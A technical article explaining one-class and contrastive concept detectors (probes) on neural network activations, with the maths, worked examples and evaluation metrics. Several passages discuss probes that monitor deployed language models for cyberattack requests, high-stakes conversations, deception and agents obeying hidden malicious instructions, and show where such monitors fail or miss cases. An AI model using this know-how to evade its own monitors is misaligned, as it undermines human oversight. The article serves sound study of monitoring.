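# One-class versus contrastive concept detectors in neural representations

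## What a concept detector is and how it is judged

A concept detector is a small program that reads the internal state of a neural network and reports whether the input has some property. The concept can be any property a person can name, such as "dog", "French text" or "deception". Researchers build these detectors to study how a network represents its input, and companies have begun to use them to monitor deployed networks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google runs them on Gemini, its main AI model, to catch requests for help with cyberattacks.

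### Activations, scores and thresholds

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and outputs a new list, called an activation. An activation is a vector, a point in a space that often has thousands of dimensions. An image network can produce one activation per picture at each layer. A language model produces one at each layer for every token (a word or a piece of a word), so a detector has to combine many activations to classify a whole text.

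A detector for the concept "dog" consists of a score and a threshold. The score is a function s(a) that turns the activation a into a single number, which should be higher when the picture contains a dog. The detector reports a dog whenever s(a) exceeds the threshold τ. The simplest useful score is a weighted sum, s(a) = w·a, with one weight for each number in the activation. A probe is a small model, usually a linear one like this, trained on a network's activations while the network stays frozen. For text, the simplest method that Kramár and colleagues describe computes w·a at every token and averages the results.

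Building a detector also requires choosing a layer. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) sought to detect conversations in which a language model's answer could do serious harm. They tested candidate layers on held-out data and chose layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B.

Activations make the information in a picture easier to extract, though they add none, since the network computes them from the pixels. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained a linear probe after each block of ResNet-50, a standard image network, to name the object in the picture. The error rate was 94% after the first block and 31% after the sixteenth. Deep in the network, a weighted sum is enough to find things that would take a complicated program to find in raw pixels. Using activations also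 saves computation, because the network produces them anyway. McKenzie and colleagues put the saving at six orders of magnitude compared with language-model monitors of similar accuracy.

### Two constructions and where they come from

A one-class detector is trained only on positives (examples that contain the concept) and accepts whatever resembles them closely enough. A contrastive detector is trained to separate positives from negatives (examples that lack the concept). "Contrastive" here means only that the training used negatives. The term is unrelated to contrastive pretraining, which trains an entire network to give similar representations to matching pairs, such as a photo and its caption.

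Khan and Madden (2014), in *One-class classification*, illustrate the difference with a classifier trained to tell fruit from vegetables. It can only output "fruit" or "vegetable", even when given a cat, whereas a model of fruit alone can reject the cat.

Writers often credit the term "one-class classification" to *Network Constraints and Multiobjective Optimization for One-Class Classification* (1996), in which Moya and Hush trained a network to draw closed boundaries around a class using only examples of that class. But *Constrained neural network architectures for target recognition*, a 1992 conference paper from Sandia National Laboratories and the University of New Mexico, had already used the term "one-class classifier", and Khan and Madden trace "single-class classification" back to Minter in 1975. The Sandia researchers wanted to pick out targets in radar images. In *One-class classifier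 networks for target recognition applications*, Moya blamed the failure of many ordinary networks at this task on their open decision boundaries. A straight line between two classes leaves an unbounded region on either side, so even an input unlike any training example gets one of the two labels.

Work on anomaly detection, the search for observations that don't fit the rest of the data, also led to similar methods. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, date its first formal definitions to the nineteenth century. Labelled anomalies are scarce and rarely cover every kind of anomaly, so the usual approach is to model the ordinary data and look for departures from it.

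Contrastive detectors on activations are much younger. Alain and Bengio introduced the word "probe" and compared their probes to thermometers placed throughout a network, which take readings without disturbing it. Their probes predicted the classes that the network itself was being trained to predict. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017; conference version 2018) let the user choose the concept. The user collects pictures of, say, striped things and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations from those of random pictures. This gives a concept activation vector (CAV), a direction in activation space that represents "striped". Some of the experiments needed only 30 pictures from a search engine. Kim and colleagues mainly wanted to measure how much stripes push a network towards classifying a picture as a zebra, but they also used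 the CAV as a detector by ranking pictures by how well their activations aligned with it.

A direction can also come from positive examples alone. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes a version of the CAV that is the average activation of the positives. Nejadgholi and colleagues devised it to stop the random choice of negatives from affecting the result. A weighted sum can therefore be one-class or contrastive, depending on the examples used to build it.

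### Two opposite uses of a one-class model

Radar target recognition and anomaly detection use the same kind of model for opposite ends, and it is easy to mix them up.

In target recognition, the detector models the concept itself. It reports a target when an input resembles the training examples and does not report unfamiliar inputs. In anomaly detection, the detector models the "normal" class instead. Ruff and colleagues define an anomaly as any point where the probability density of normal data falls below a threshold, so this detector does report unfamiliar inputs.

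Suppose someone fits a one-class model to pictures of dogs and then tests it on a picture of a llama. As a dog detector, it correctly detects nothing. But if the same model is used with a kennel's security camera to flag anything unusual, the same computed distance triggers an alarm, which is a mistake if the llama is harmless. The claim that "one-class models are safe on inputs they have never seen" can therefore be true of the first use and false of the second.

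Unusual members of the modelled class cause errors in both concept detectors and anomaly detectors. Ruff and colleagues mention the LaPerm, a rare breed, as an outlier among cats. A cat detector with too tight a boundary will miss the LaPerm, and an anomaly detector with the same boundary will wrongly flag it as an anomaly.

### Counting the errors

A dog detector can report a dog where there is none (a false positive) or miss one that is there (a false negative). The table shows how often a hypothetical detector makes each error on a test set in which half the pictures show dogs, and on a stream of pictures in which one in 1,000 does.

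| Outcome | Dog in picture? | Detector reports a dog? | Test set (2,000 pictures) | Stream (100,000 pictures) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive | yes | yes | 900 | 90 |
| False negative | yes | no | 100 | 10 |
| False positive | no | yes | 10 | 999 |
| True negative | no | no | 990 | 98,901 |

The true positive rate is the share of pictures with dogs that the detector flags, here 900 out of 1,000, or 90%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of pictures without dogs that it flags, here 10 out of 1,000, or 1%. Each rate is the same in both columns. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so neither means much without the other.

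Researchers often want a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold, and the usual choice is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The name comes from a plot of the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold, but there is an easier way to think of it. Pick one positive and one negative at random. AUROC is the probability that the positive has the higher score, with a tie counting as half:

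AUROC = Pr(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ Pr(s⁺ = s⁻)

If three dog pictures score 9, 7 and 4 and three other pictures score 6, 3 and 1, the dog picture scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

FPR@95 is a more practical measure. It is the share of negatives that a detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of positives. AUROC and FPR@95 can give very different impressions of the same detector. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, tested an older method for telling familiar images from unfamiliar ones. In one comparison, its AUROC was 0.953, which sounds excellent, but its FPR@95 was 34.7%.

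Comparing such figures across papers takes some care because authors differ on which class they call "positive". Liang and colleagues call the familiar images positive, so their 34.7% is the share of unfamiliar images mistaken for familiar ones. *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021) uses the opposite convention, so its false positives are familiar inputs flagged as unfamiliar. Swapping the labels and reversing the score leaves AUROC unchanged but can change FPR@95 a great deal. For concept detectors, "positive" means that the concept is present.

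In recent work on language models, detectors that rank examples well can still be unreliable at a fixed threshold. The preferred probe of McKenzie and colleagues averaged an AUROC above 0.95 on their development data, but on the test data their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false positive rate. Their best language-model monitor caught 55%. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) tested probes that detect mistakes in language models' calls to outside software. At thresholds that caught 90% of the mistakes, probes on models with 70 billion parameters wrongly flagged about 34% of correct calls on average, and probes on models with around 8 billion flagged 50–60%.

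*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) describes a probe that predicts whether an AI agent will obey malicious instructions hidden in its data. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.922, but with a threshold meant to keep false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. Gao had required at least 40 such cases before drawing firm conclusions, so the result is weak evidence about that particular probe. It still shows that a detector can have a high AUROC and be useless at the low false-alarm rates that matter in practice.

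All of these measures need negatives. Khan and Madden point out that positives alone allow an estimate of the false negative rate and leave the false positive rate entirely unknown. So a one-class detector does without negatives in training, but nobody can say how often it raises false alarms until someone tests it on some. Gao gives a minimum number. To certify a threshold with confidence 1 − δ that its false positive rate is at most α, one needs at least m independent negatives, where

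m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

At 95% confidence, that comes to 59 negatives for a 5% rate and 299 for a 1% rate. The guarantee holds only if later negatives are of the same kind.

That condition is demanding because a detector's false positive rate depends on which negatives it is tested on. A dog detector may never flag a teapot and still flag half of all wolves. Wolves are hard negatives for "dog" because they lack the concept but closely resemble things that have it. Kramár and colleagues measure false positives separately on ordinary harmless requests, hard negatives and long random traffic. The hard negatives matter in practice because a request for help defending a computer system can closely resemble a request for help attacking one. The long random traffic was not used to train the probe or set its threshold, so it tests how the probe performs on a new kind of input.

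### When the concept is rare

In the last column of the table, the dog detector still catches 90% of dogs and wrongly flags only 1% of other pictures. But dogs are now so rare that this 1% amounts to 999 pictures, against 90 correctly flagged dogs. As a result, about 8% of the 1,089 pictures it flags are dogs, compared with 99% on the balanced test set.

Bayes' theorem gives the general rule. If a share π of inputs contains the concept, the probability that a report is correct is

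π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

where TPR is the true positive rate. Better detection barely helps. A detector that caught every single dog would still be right only 9% of the time. To make half of the reports correct while catching 90% of dogs, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%, less than a tenth of what it was. AUROC gives no warning of any of this, because it doesn't change with the proportion of positives.

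This problem also arises in computer security. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) considers a hypothetical small computer installation that writes a million log records a day, about 20 of them from real break-ins. Even if a detector caught all 20, a false positive rate of one in 100,000 would make a third of its alarms false. At one in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected that people would stop responding to them. The same arithmetic applies to any detector of something rare.

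Checking an AI agent's work repeatedly during a task increases the chance of a false alarm. Gao calculates that if a detector makes ten independent checks, each with a 5% false positive rate, 40% of innocent tasks will trigger at least one alarm. With 20 checks, it is 64%. Real checks on one task are rarely independent, so the true figure will usually be lower, but it can't be calculated from the rate for a single check.

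One way to reduce false alarms is to use the detector only to select inputs for a closer check. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that their probes could serve as a first filter, but could not be used alone where a false alarm would directly affect a user. In the dog example, the filter would pass on 1,089 of the 100,000 pictures. If a slower second check kept all 90 dogs and dismissed 99% of the false alarms, about 10 false alarms would remain. That estimate is optimistic, because the second check may well make the same mistakes as the first. Kramár and colleagues tested this approach on cyberattack requests, using a full language model for the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain. The combination made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide.

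## Detectors built from positive examples alone

A one-class detector for "dog" draws a boundary around the activations a₁, …, aₙ of n dog pictures. The usual goal is to find the smallest region that contains most of these activations, since a large enough region would also contain the activations of every other picture.

### The smallest region that holds most positives

Suppose dog activations follow a probability density p, which is high where they are common and low where they are rare. Choose a share α of dogs that the detector may miss, say 5%. The target, as Ruff and colleagues define it, is then

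C_α = the region C of smallest volume for which Pr(a ∈ C) ≥ 1 − α

where a is the activation of a randomly chosen positive. This region is a density level set, meaning that it consists of all the points where p(a) exceeds some threshold τ_α. To see why, imagine a region that left out a dense spot and included a sparse one. Swapping equal volumes of the two would bring in more dogs than it lost, so the region could then shrink somewhere else.

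For a concept detector, α is the false negative rate (in anomaly detection it is the false alarm rate). The definition does not include the false positive rate, so volume serves as a proxy for it. Ruff and colleagues show that minimising volume amounts to guarding against negatives spread evenly over the whole space. Real negatives are distributed unevenly. Wolves, for example, lie close to dogs in activation space, and most of that space is empty.

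The smallest region also depends on the coordinates. Rotating or stretching the space doesn't change which region is smallest, because a linear change multiplies all volumes by the same factor. A nonlinear change can make a different region the smallest. For example, if a positive number x has density e^(−x), the smallest interval that holds 90% of the values runs from 0 to 2.3. If we replace each value by its logarithm, the smallest interval corresponds to values of x from about 0.08 to 3.9, so x = 3 now falls inside it and x = 0.01 falls outside. Each layer of a neural network applies a nonlinear change to the one before, so the same dogs have different smallest regions at different layers, and we can't use volume to decide which layer is right.

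The definition is useful only if the positives lie in a small part of the space, which Ruff and colleagues call the concentration assumption. This assumption does not require the negatives to be concentrated.

Estimating p directly is rarely practical. With general-purpose density estimators, the number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A full density also provides the level set for every α, but the detector needs only one. Practical methods therefore assume a shape for the region, fit its boundary directly, or measure distances to known positives.

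### Balls and ellipsoids

The simplest detector averages the positives to get a mean μ and scores a new activation by how close it is:

s(a) = −‖a − μ‖²

Here ‖a − μ‖ is the Euclidean distance between a and μ. The accepted region is therefore a ball, which suits the positives only if they spread equally in every direction.

The Gaussian model adds the covariance matrix Σ, the average of (aᵢ − μ)(aᵢ − μ)ᵀ over the positives. It records how much the positives vary along each dimension and which dimensions vary together. The Mahalanobis distance uses it to measure distance in units of the positives' own spread:

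M(a) = √[(a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)]

Suppose the activations have two uncorrelated dimensions with mean (0, 0) and variances 9 and 1. The Mahalanobis distance is then M = √(x²/9 + y²). The points (3, 0) and (0, 3) are both 3 units from the mean in ordinary distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1 and 3. Many dog examples lie that far from the mean along the first axis, but very few do along the second.

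*ReMaD* (2026) describes another way to get the same numbers, which is to "whiten" the data (rescale it to have variance 1 in every direction) and then use ordinary distance. In the example, whitening divides the first coordinate by 3, which moves (3, 0) to (1, 0) and leaves (0, 3) unchanged.

If the dogs are Gaussian, 95% of them lie within a Mahalanobis distance of 2.45 in two dimensions, so a detector with α = 5% accepts (3, 0) and rejects (0, 3). A circle around the mean would need a radius of about 6 to hold 95% of the dogs. It would accept both points and cover twice the area of the ellipse. The ellipse is the level set here, because a threshold on M is also a threshold on the Gaussian's density.

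Linear discriminant analysis, a standard classifier, uses the same means and covariance but picks the class that fits better. Kaymak, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning After Model Deployment* that this makes it unsuitable for detecting new classes. Detecting them requires measuring the absolute distance to each class.

Real activations are not exactly Gaussian, and their lengths can vary in ways that have little to do with the concept. Müller and Hein's refinement, Mahalanobis++, divides each activation by its length before fitting the model. According to *MahaVar* (2026), this brings the data closer to the Gaussian assumption. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) notes that the score no longer depends on length. The refinement therefore also discards any information that the length carried about the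 concept.

Some Gaussian models of concepts aren't one-class, because they depend on negative examples as well as positive ones. For concepts such as "bird", *Beyond Single Concept Vector* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) fitted a Gaussian to the weights of 1,000 probes, each trained on 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives. This Gaussian describes how much the probe's direction changes with the training sample, not where the positives lie.

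### Fitting the boundary directly

Support vector data description (SVDD) looks for the smallest ball around the positives without estimating a density first. Tax and Duin (2004), in *Support Vector Data Description*, wanted a boundary that covers the target data with "no superfluous space". For a ball with centre c and radius R, the problem is to

minimise R² + (1/(νn)) · (ξ₁ + … + ξₙ)

subject to ‖aᵢ − c‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every positive.

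The slack ξᵢ is zero for a positive inside the ball and grows as the positive moves farther outside it. The parameter ν, between 0 and 1, sets the penalty for leaving positives outside.

The parameter ν also limits how many positives fall outside the ball. If R² grows by a tiny amount ε, the first term rises by ε and the second falls by ε/(νn) for each positive outside. Growing the ball therefore lowers the objective when more than νn positives are outside, and shrinking it lowers the objective when fewer than νn are outside or on the boundary. At the best radius, then, at most a share ν of the positives lies outside, and at least a share ν lies outside or on the boundary. With 200 positives and ν = 0.05, at most ten fall outside. In practice ν plays the role of α.

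Only the positives on or outside the boundary determine the centre. This makes the ball sensitive to odd examples when ν is very small. If the positives are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 14 and all must fit inside, the centre and radius are both 7, so the detector accepts everything between 3 and 14 even though no positives lie there. The same property helps when the sample has the wrong proportions. Adding more poodles moves the mean towards poodles, but it need not move a boundary that already encloses them. Ruff and colleagues judge that one-class boundaries are more robust to such sampling bias than density models and need less data, but are worse at ranking the points they accept.

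A ball is a crude shape, so SVDD is usually used with a kernel, a similarity function that acts as a dot product in a much larger space. A common choice is k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/h²). A ball in the larger space can correspond to a curved region in activation space, or to several separate regions. The score becomes a weighted sum of the new activation's similarities to the positives on or outside the boundary. If the width h is too small, each positive gets its own small region, and testing on held-out dogs will reveal the problem. If h is too large, the regions merge into one that is too big, which can only be detected by testing on negatives.

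The one-class support vector machine (SVM) of Schölkopf, Platt and colleagues (2001), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, uses a flat boundary instead. It separates the positives from the origin, the point where every coordinate is zero, by the widest possible margin:

minimise ½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/(νn)) · (ξ₁ + … + ξₙ)

subject to w·φ(aᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every positive.

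Here φ(a) is the position of a in the kernel's space, ρ/‖w‖ is the margin, and ν means the same as before. With the kernel above, every φ(a) has length 1, so all the points lie on a sphere. A plane and a ball can cut the same cap off a sphere, so the one-class SVM and SVDD become the same detector.

Without a kernel they are very different. The one-class SVM then accepts everything with w·a ≥ ρ, which is an unbounded half-space, so training without negatives doesn't guarantee a closed region. Moya blamed this kind of open boundary for the failures of ordinary networks on radar targets. The one-class SVM also treats the origin as its only negative example, but there is no particular reason an activation of all zeros should mean "no dog".

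### Neighbours and subspaces

A nearest-neighbour detector stores the positives without fitting a shape to them. It scores a new activation a as s(a) = −r_k(a), where r_k(a) is the distance from a to the k-th closest positive. This score gives a rough estimate of density, because a ball of radius r_k(a) around a contains k of the n positives. The density there is about k/n divided by the ball's volume, so a smaller r_k(a) means a higher density.

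*A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (Linderman, Chen and Linderman, 2025) describes this score as a way to relax the assumptions behind Mahalanobis distance. The difference matters when the positives form separate groups. Suppose they are the numbers 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12. Their mean is 6, so a Gaussian fitted to them treats 6 as the most typical value. A nearest-neighbour detector can reject 6 because the nearest positive is 4 units away.

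With k = 1, a single mislabelled positive makes the detector accept everything near it. A larger k requires several positives nearby, but makes the detector miss small groups of positives. The method also has to store its examples, so Kaymak and colleagues could not use it in their system, which could not store past data.

A subspace detector assumes that the positives lie close to a flat surface with far fewer dimensions than the whole space. Principal component analysis finds this surface by taking the direction in which the positives vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. After r directions, collected as the rows of a matrix W, the detector measures how far a new activation lies from the surface:

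s(a) = −‖(a − μ) − WᵀW(a − μ)‖²

This makes a hard choice between directions that count fully and directions that don't count at all (a conceptor, a related construction, gives them graded weights instead). Keeping only the first axis of the two-dimensional example gives these distances:

| Point | Ordinary distance to the mean | Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
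| (3, 0) | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 3) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| (30, 0) | 30 | 10 | 0 |

The point (30, 0) is ten standard deviations from the mean, but it lies exactly in the subspace, so the subspace detector accepts it. The region this detector accepts is also unbounded.

### Why the largest variation need not be the concept

The first principal component of the positive examples need not be a "dog direction", because principal components describe how dogs differ from one another, not what they have in common. Dog pictures vary in lighting, background and the size of the animal, and any of these may dominate the variance. If every dog activated a "dog" feature equally strongly, that feature would have no variance among the positives, and no principal component would capture it.

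In the two-dimensional example, suppose cats have the same variances as dogs but a mean of (0, 6). Dogs and cats then differ only along the second axis, where dogs vary least, so scores on the first principal component don't distinguish them. The subspace detector does better because it measures what that component leaves out, which is 6 units for the average cat. If the cats' mean were (12, 0) instead, the subspace detector would miss the difference, but the average cat would have a Mahalanobis distance of 4.

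Low variance among the positives doesn't prove that a coordinate is relevant either. A coordinate that barely varies across all inputs will also barely vary among dogs, and Mahalanobis distance will magnify small deviations in it. From positive examples alone, we can't tell whether a coordinate is constant only for dogs or for all inputs.

The mean causes a related problem for detectors that score by direction. The dogs' mean can be written as μ = m + v, where m is the average activation over inputs of all kinds and v is the difference specific to dogs. In many layers m is much longer than v, partly because many networks replace negative values with zero, which leaves every class average with no negative coordinates.

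Suppose the dogs' mean is (10, 1) and the cats' mean is (10, −1). Their cosine similarity is 0.98, so they point in almost the same direction. If the detector scores by the dot product with the dogs' mean, an average dog scores 101 and an average cat 99. A cat with a slightly stronger activation, at (11, −1), scores 109, higher than the average dog. The positives-only concept activation vector that Lee and colleagues describe has this weakness when used on raw activations, as does the one-class SVM without a kernel. Distance-based detectors avoid it because a − μ cancels the shared offset. A directional detector can avoid it by subtracting m first, but estimating m takes a sample of other inputs, so the detector no longer depends on positives alone.

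### Setting a threshold without negatives

Tax and Duin (2001) point out that, unlike an ordinary classifier, a one-class detector has examples on only one side of its boundary, which makes it hard to decide how tightly the boundary should fit in each direction. The standard solution is to score some positives and place the threshold so that a share α of them falls outside, which controls only the miss rate. With 200 dogs as the positives and α = 5%, the ten lowest-scoring dogs fall outside.

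The positives used to set the threshold should be different from those used to fit the model, because in high dimensions the model fits its own training examples much more closely than new ones. If a Gaussian is fitted to 1,536 positives in 768 dimensions, and the positives really are Gaussian, the average squared Mahalanobis distance is about 768 for the fitted positives and about 1,540 for new ones. A threshold based on the fitted positives would reject practically every new positive. When there are no more positives than dimensions, the fitted positives normally all have the same Mahalanobis distance, so their scores can't be used to set a threshold.

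Gao's formula for false positive rates also applies to miss rates. If the threshold is the lowest score among 59 held-out positives, one can be 95% confident that the detector misses at most 5% of positives of the same kind.

### How many positives a covariance needs

A covariance matrix in d dimensions contains d(d + 1)/2 separate numbers, which is about 295,000 for d = 768 and 34 million for d = 8,192, the width of Llama-3.3-70B. Since n positives can vary around their mean in at most n − 1 directions, the matrix estimated from them has no inverse unless there are at least d + 1 positives. Even then the estimate is poor. If the true variance is 1 in every direction, ten positives per dimension (about 82,000 for Llama-3.3-70B) still produce estimates that range from about 0.47 to 1.73, depending on the direction.

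In practice, far fewer can be enough. In *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023) studied chatbots that must detect when a request matches none of their known intents. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model with 768-dimensional activations, on five examples of each intent, then varied only the number of activations used to estimate the covariance. The AUROC rose from 0.85 with 60 activations to 0.99 with about 30,000, and most of the improvement came within the first 400.

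They also tried to repair the estimate from the few examples available. Shrinkage mixes the estimated covariance with a matrix that has the same variance in every direction:

Σ_shrunk = (1 − λ)Σ + λ (tr Σ / d) I

Here tr Σ is the sum of the variances, I is the identity matrix, and λ sets the strength of the mixing. The mixing leaves no direction with zero variance, so the inverse exists. With λ = 0.1 and five examples per intent, the AUROC rose from 0.85 to 0.94. On a version of the data with only three intents (15 examples in all), it rose from 0.71 to 0.95. Keeping only the variance of each coordinate worked almost as well. With 1,500 examples, shrinkage no longer helped.

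This result is encouraging for detectors built from few positive examples, but a single concept in a general-purpose model may be much harder to detect this way. The network here had already learned to tell the intents apart, and such training tends to pull the examples of each intent into a tight cluster.

Another option is to estimate the covariance from other concepts. Kaymak and colleagues estimate one shared covariance from an initial set of classes and freeze it. Each new class then needs only a mean, which they update one example at a time. This leaves much less to estimate for each new class, but the shared matrix may not suit it. Linderman and colleagues compared the covariances of 1,000 image classes in the activations of a vision transformer and found larger differences than chance would produce. Some classes were more spread out than average in nearly every dimension, and others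 were less spread out.

Even a modest mismatch of this kind can greatly increase the miss rate. Suppose a threshold in 100 dimensions misses 5% of a class that matches the shared covariance. It would miss 38% of a class with 20% more variance in every direction. Setting a separate threshold for each concept on its own held-out positives corrects an error in the covariance's overall size but not in its shape. Linderman and colleagues prefer to give each class its own covariance and pull it towards the shared one, with a strength estimated from the data. They found that full matrices could still overfit, so they also developed versions that ignore correlations.

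### When the positives do not form a cluster

These detectors assume that the positives are compact, but for some concepts they can't be. The positives for "not a dog" are pictures of teapots, llamas, bridges and everything else that isn't a dog. The smallest region that holds 95% of them covers nearly all of the representation space that pictures occupy. It leaves out the sparsest areas, but dogs lie in a dense one, among wolves, foxes and cats, so the detector will classify many dogs as "not a dog". The remedy is to fit the detector to dogs, which are the negatives for this concept, and reverse the score.

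"Deception" is a harder case. A language model might lie about a tax return, give false praise to a poem or bluff at poker. These texts have little in common except that the model's statements conflict with the evidence it has. If activations at the chosen layer vary mainly with topic, the deceptive examples will form one clump per topic, each surrounded by honest text on the same topic. An ellipsoid stretched over all the clumps would accept a lot of honest text. A nearest-neighbour detector would reject text in the gaps between clumps but still accept an honest tax return because it resembles a dishonest one.

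Positive examples alone are enough to partly check a detector. One can fit it to every kind of deception except one and measure how much of the omitted kind it misses. A high miss rate shows that the kinds don't form a single cluster. A low miss rate is less informative, because a detector that accepts everything would also have a low miss rate.

The positive examples also have to be representative. If every training picture shows a dog on grass, a tight boundary around those examples makes grass part of the concept and excludes dogs on sofas. Nothing in the data indicates that the grass is irrelevant, because no picture shows grass without a dog.

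Mislabelled positives distort the region in the opposite way. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) notes that such contamination can make the estimated mean and covariance unstable. Suppose dogs have variance 1 along some direction, and 5% of the examples labelled as dogs are something else, 10 units away. The contamination shifts the mean by half a unit and raises the variance to almost 6. The mislabelled examples are ten standard deviations from the mean of the real dogs, but only about four from the mean under the fitted model. A larger α tightens the boundary and can exclude some of them, but also misses more dogs.

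Finally, distances at the chosen layer have to reflect the concept. They don't in raw pixels, where, as Ruff and colleagues note, a dog can be more similar to a cat with matching fur than some cats are to each other. Deeper layers are better, but the success of linear probes there doesn't prove that distances reflect the concept. A probe can use only the direction that matters, whereas a distance combines differences along all directions, and the irrelevant differences can outweigh the relevant one.

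Deep SVDD trains the network itself to bring the positives together by minimising the average squared distance between the network's outputs and a fixed centre. Without further constraints, a network can do this perfectly by mapping every input to that centre, which makes it useless for telling dogs from teapots. Freezing a pretrained network prevents this collapse. But the frozen network's geometry comes from its earlier training, often on labelled classes, so a detector built from dogs alone may still work only because the network learned from pictures of other things.

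## Detectors trained against negative examples

A detector trained with negative examples can learn from real false positives instead of using the size of a region as a proxy for them. Most such detectors for activations are linear. They compute w·a + b and detect the concept when the result is above zero, so the boundary is a flat surface perpendicular to w. The methods differ in how they choose w and b.

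### Logistic regression and the linear SVM

Logistic regression turns the score into a probability:

p(a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·a + b)))

With yᵢ = 1 for positives and yᵢ = 0 for negatives, it minimises

−Σ [yᵢ ln p(aᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − p(aᵢ))] + λ‖w‖²

The first part is large when the probe gives a confident wrong answer. The second part, the regularisation, keeps the weights small. The simplest fitting procedure starts from w = 0 and repeats a small step of size η:

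w ← w + η [Σ (yᵢ − p(aᵢ)) aᵢ − 2λw]

Each training step adds the positive examples to w and subtracts the negative ones, weighting each example by the probe's current error on it. At the start every probability is ½, so with equal numbers of positives and negatives, the first step points from the average negative to the average positive. Later steps depend more on the examples the probe still gets wrong or barely gets right.

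The resulting probabilities apply only if the concept is as common in use as it was in training. If half the training examples were dogs but only one picture in 1,000 shows a dog in practice, b should fall by ln 999, or about 6.9.

The linear support vector machine (SVM) uses labels tᵢ = +1 and −1 and minimises

(1/n) Σ max(0, 1 − tᵢ(w·aᵢ + b)) + λ‖w‖²

An example adds nothing to an SVM's loss once it is on the correct side of the boundary by a sufficient margin. The final direction therefore depends only on the examples at the edge of the margin, inside it or on the wrong side of the boundary, which are called support vectors. These are often a small minority of the examples in a space with few dimensions, but usually not in activation space. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel et al., 2025) fitted SVMs to 50 pictures of a concept and 50 random pictures, using activations from a late layer of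 ResNet50. On average, 77% of the concept pictures and 98% of the random ones were support vectors.

When there are more dimensions than examples, a flat surface can usually separate the training examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. High accuracy on those examples is therefore not evidence that the detector has learned the concept. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, found perfect separation for all 148 concepts they tried. Unregularised logistic regression also has no best solution when the examples are separable, because doubling a w that separates them makes every correct answer more confident. Plain gradient descent slowly turns w toward the direction with the widest margin, but other fitting algorithms can produce noticeably different directions from the same data.

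### Difference-in-means and linear discriminant analysis

Difference-in-means needs no iterative fitting. It takes the mean μ⁺ of the positives and the mean μ⁻ of the negatives and sets

w = μ⁺ − μ⁻ and b = −w·(μ⁺ + μ⁻)/2

which puts the threshold halfway between the two means. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, call this direction a Pattern-CAV. They arrived at it by turning the usual regression around, so that it predicts the activation from the label and not the label from the activation. FastCAV, the method of Schmalwasser and colleagues, takes the direction from the mean of all the examples to the mean of the positives. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, point out that with equal numbers of positives and negatives this is exactly half of μ⁺ − μ⁻. The two methods then give the same detector.

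Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) also corrects for the spread of the data:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

Here Σ is the covariance of the examples around their own class mean, pooled over positives and negatives. If both classes are Gaussian with this covariance, no detector, linear or nonlinear, ranks examples better than LDA. If the spread is the same in every direction, LDA reduces to difference-in-means.

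### Noise that positives and negatives share

Suppose a dog in the picture adds 2 to the first coordinate of the activation and nothing to the second. Pictures with dogs then have mean activation (2, 0), and other pictures have mean (0, 0). Brightness adds the same amount to both coordinates, and this amount varies between pictures with variance 4. Each coordinate also has independent noise with variance 1. Each coordinate therefore has variance 5, and the covariance between them is 4.

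Difference-in-means gives the direction (2, 0), while LDA gives a multiple of (5, −4). The second coordinate contains no information about dogs but measures brightness, so subtracting it removes much of the brightness from the first. This raises the AUROC from 0.74 to 0.85.

With enough data and little regularisation, logistic regression converges to the LDA direction in this example, and SVMs also tend towards it. Pahde and colleagues prove that when two directions separate the class means equally, logistic regression favours the one along which the data vary less, and they give a similar result for SVMs.

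The best direction depends on the purpose. Finding how the network represents dogs, or removing "dog" from an activation, requires the direction (1, 0), which is 39 degrees away from (5, −4). Pahde and colleagues tested this by adding artificial concepts, such as a printed timestamp, to medical images and comparing each image with and without the concept to find the true direction. In VGG16, an image network, difference-in-means was closer to that direction at every layer, but the SVM was better at detecting which images had the concept. They accept that classifier weights may be the better choice when the aim is detection.

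The correction for brightness works only if brightness affects both coordinates equally. An unusual picture with no dog and an activation of (0, −3) would score 12 on the direction (5, −4), while the average dog picture scores 10.

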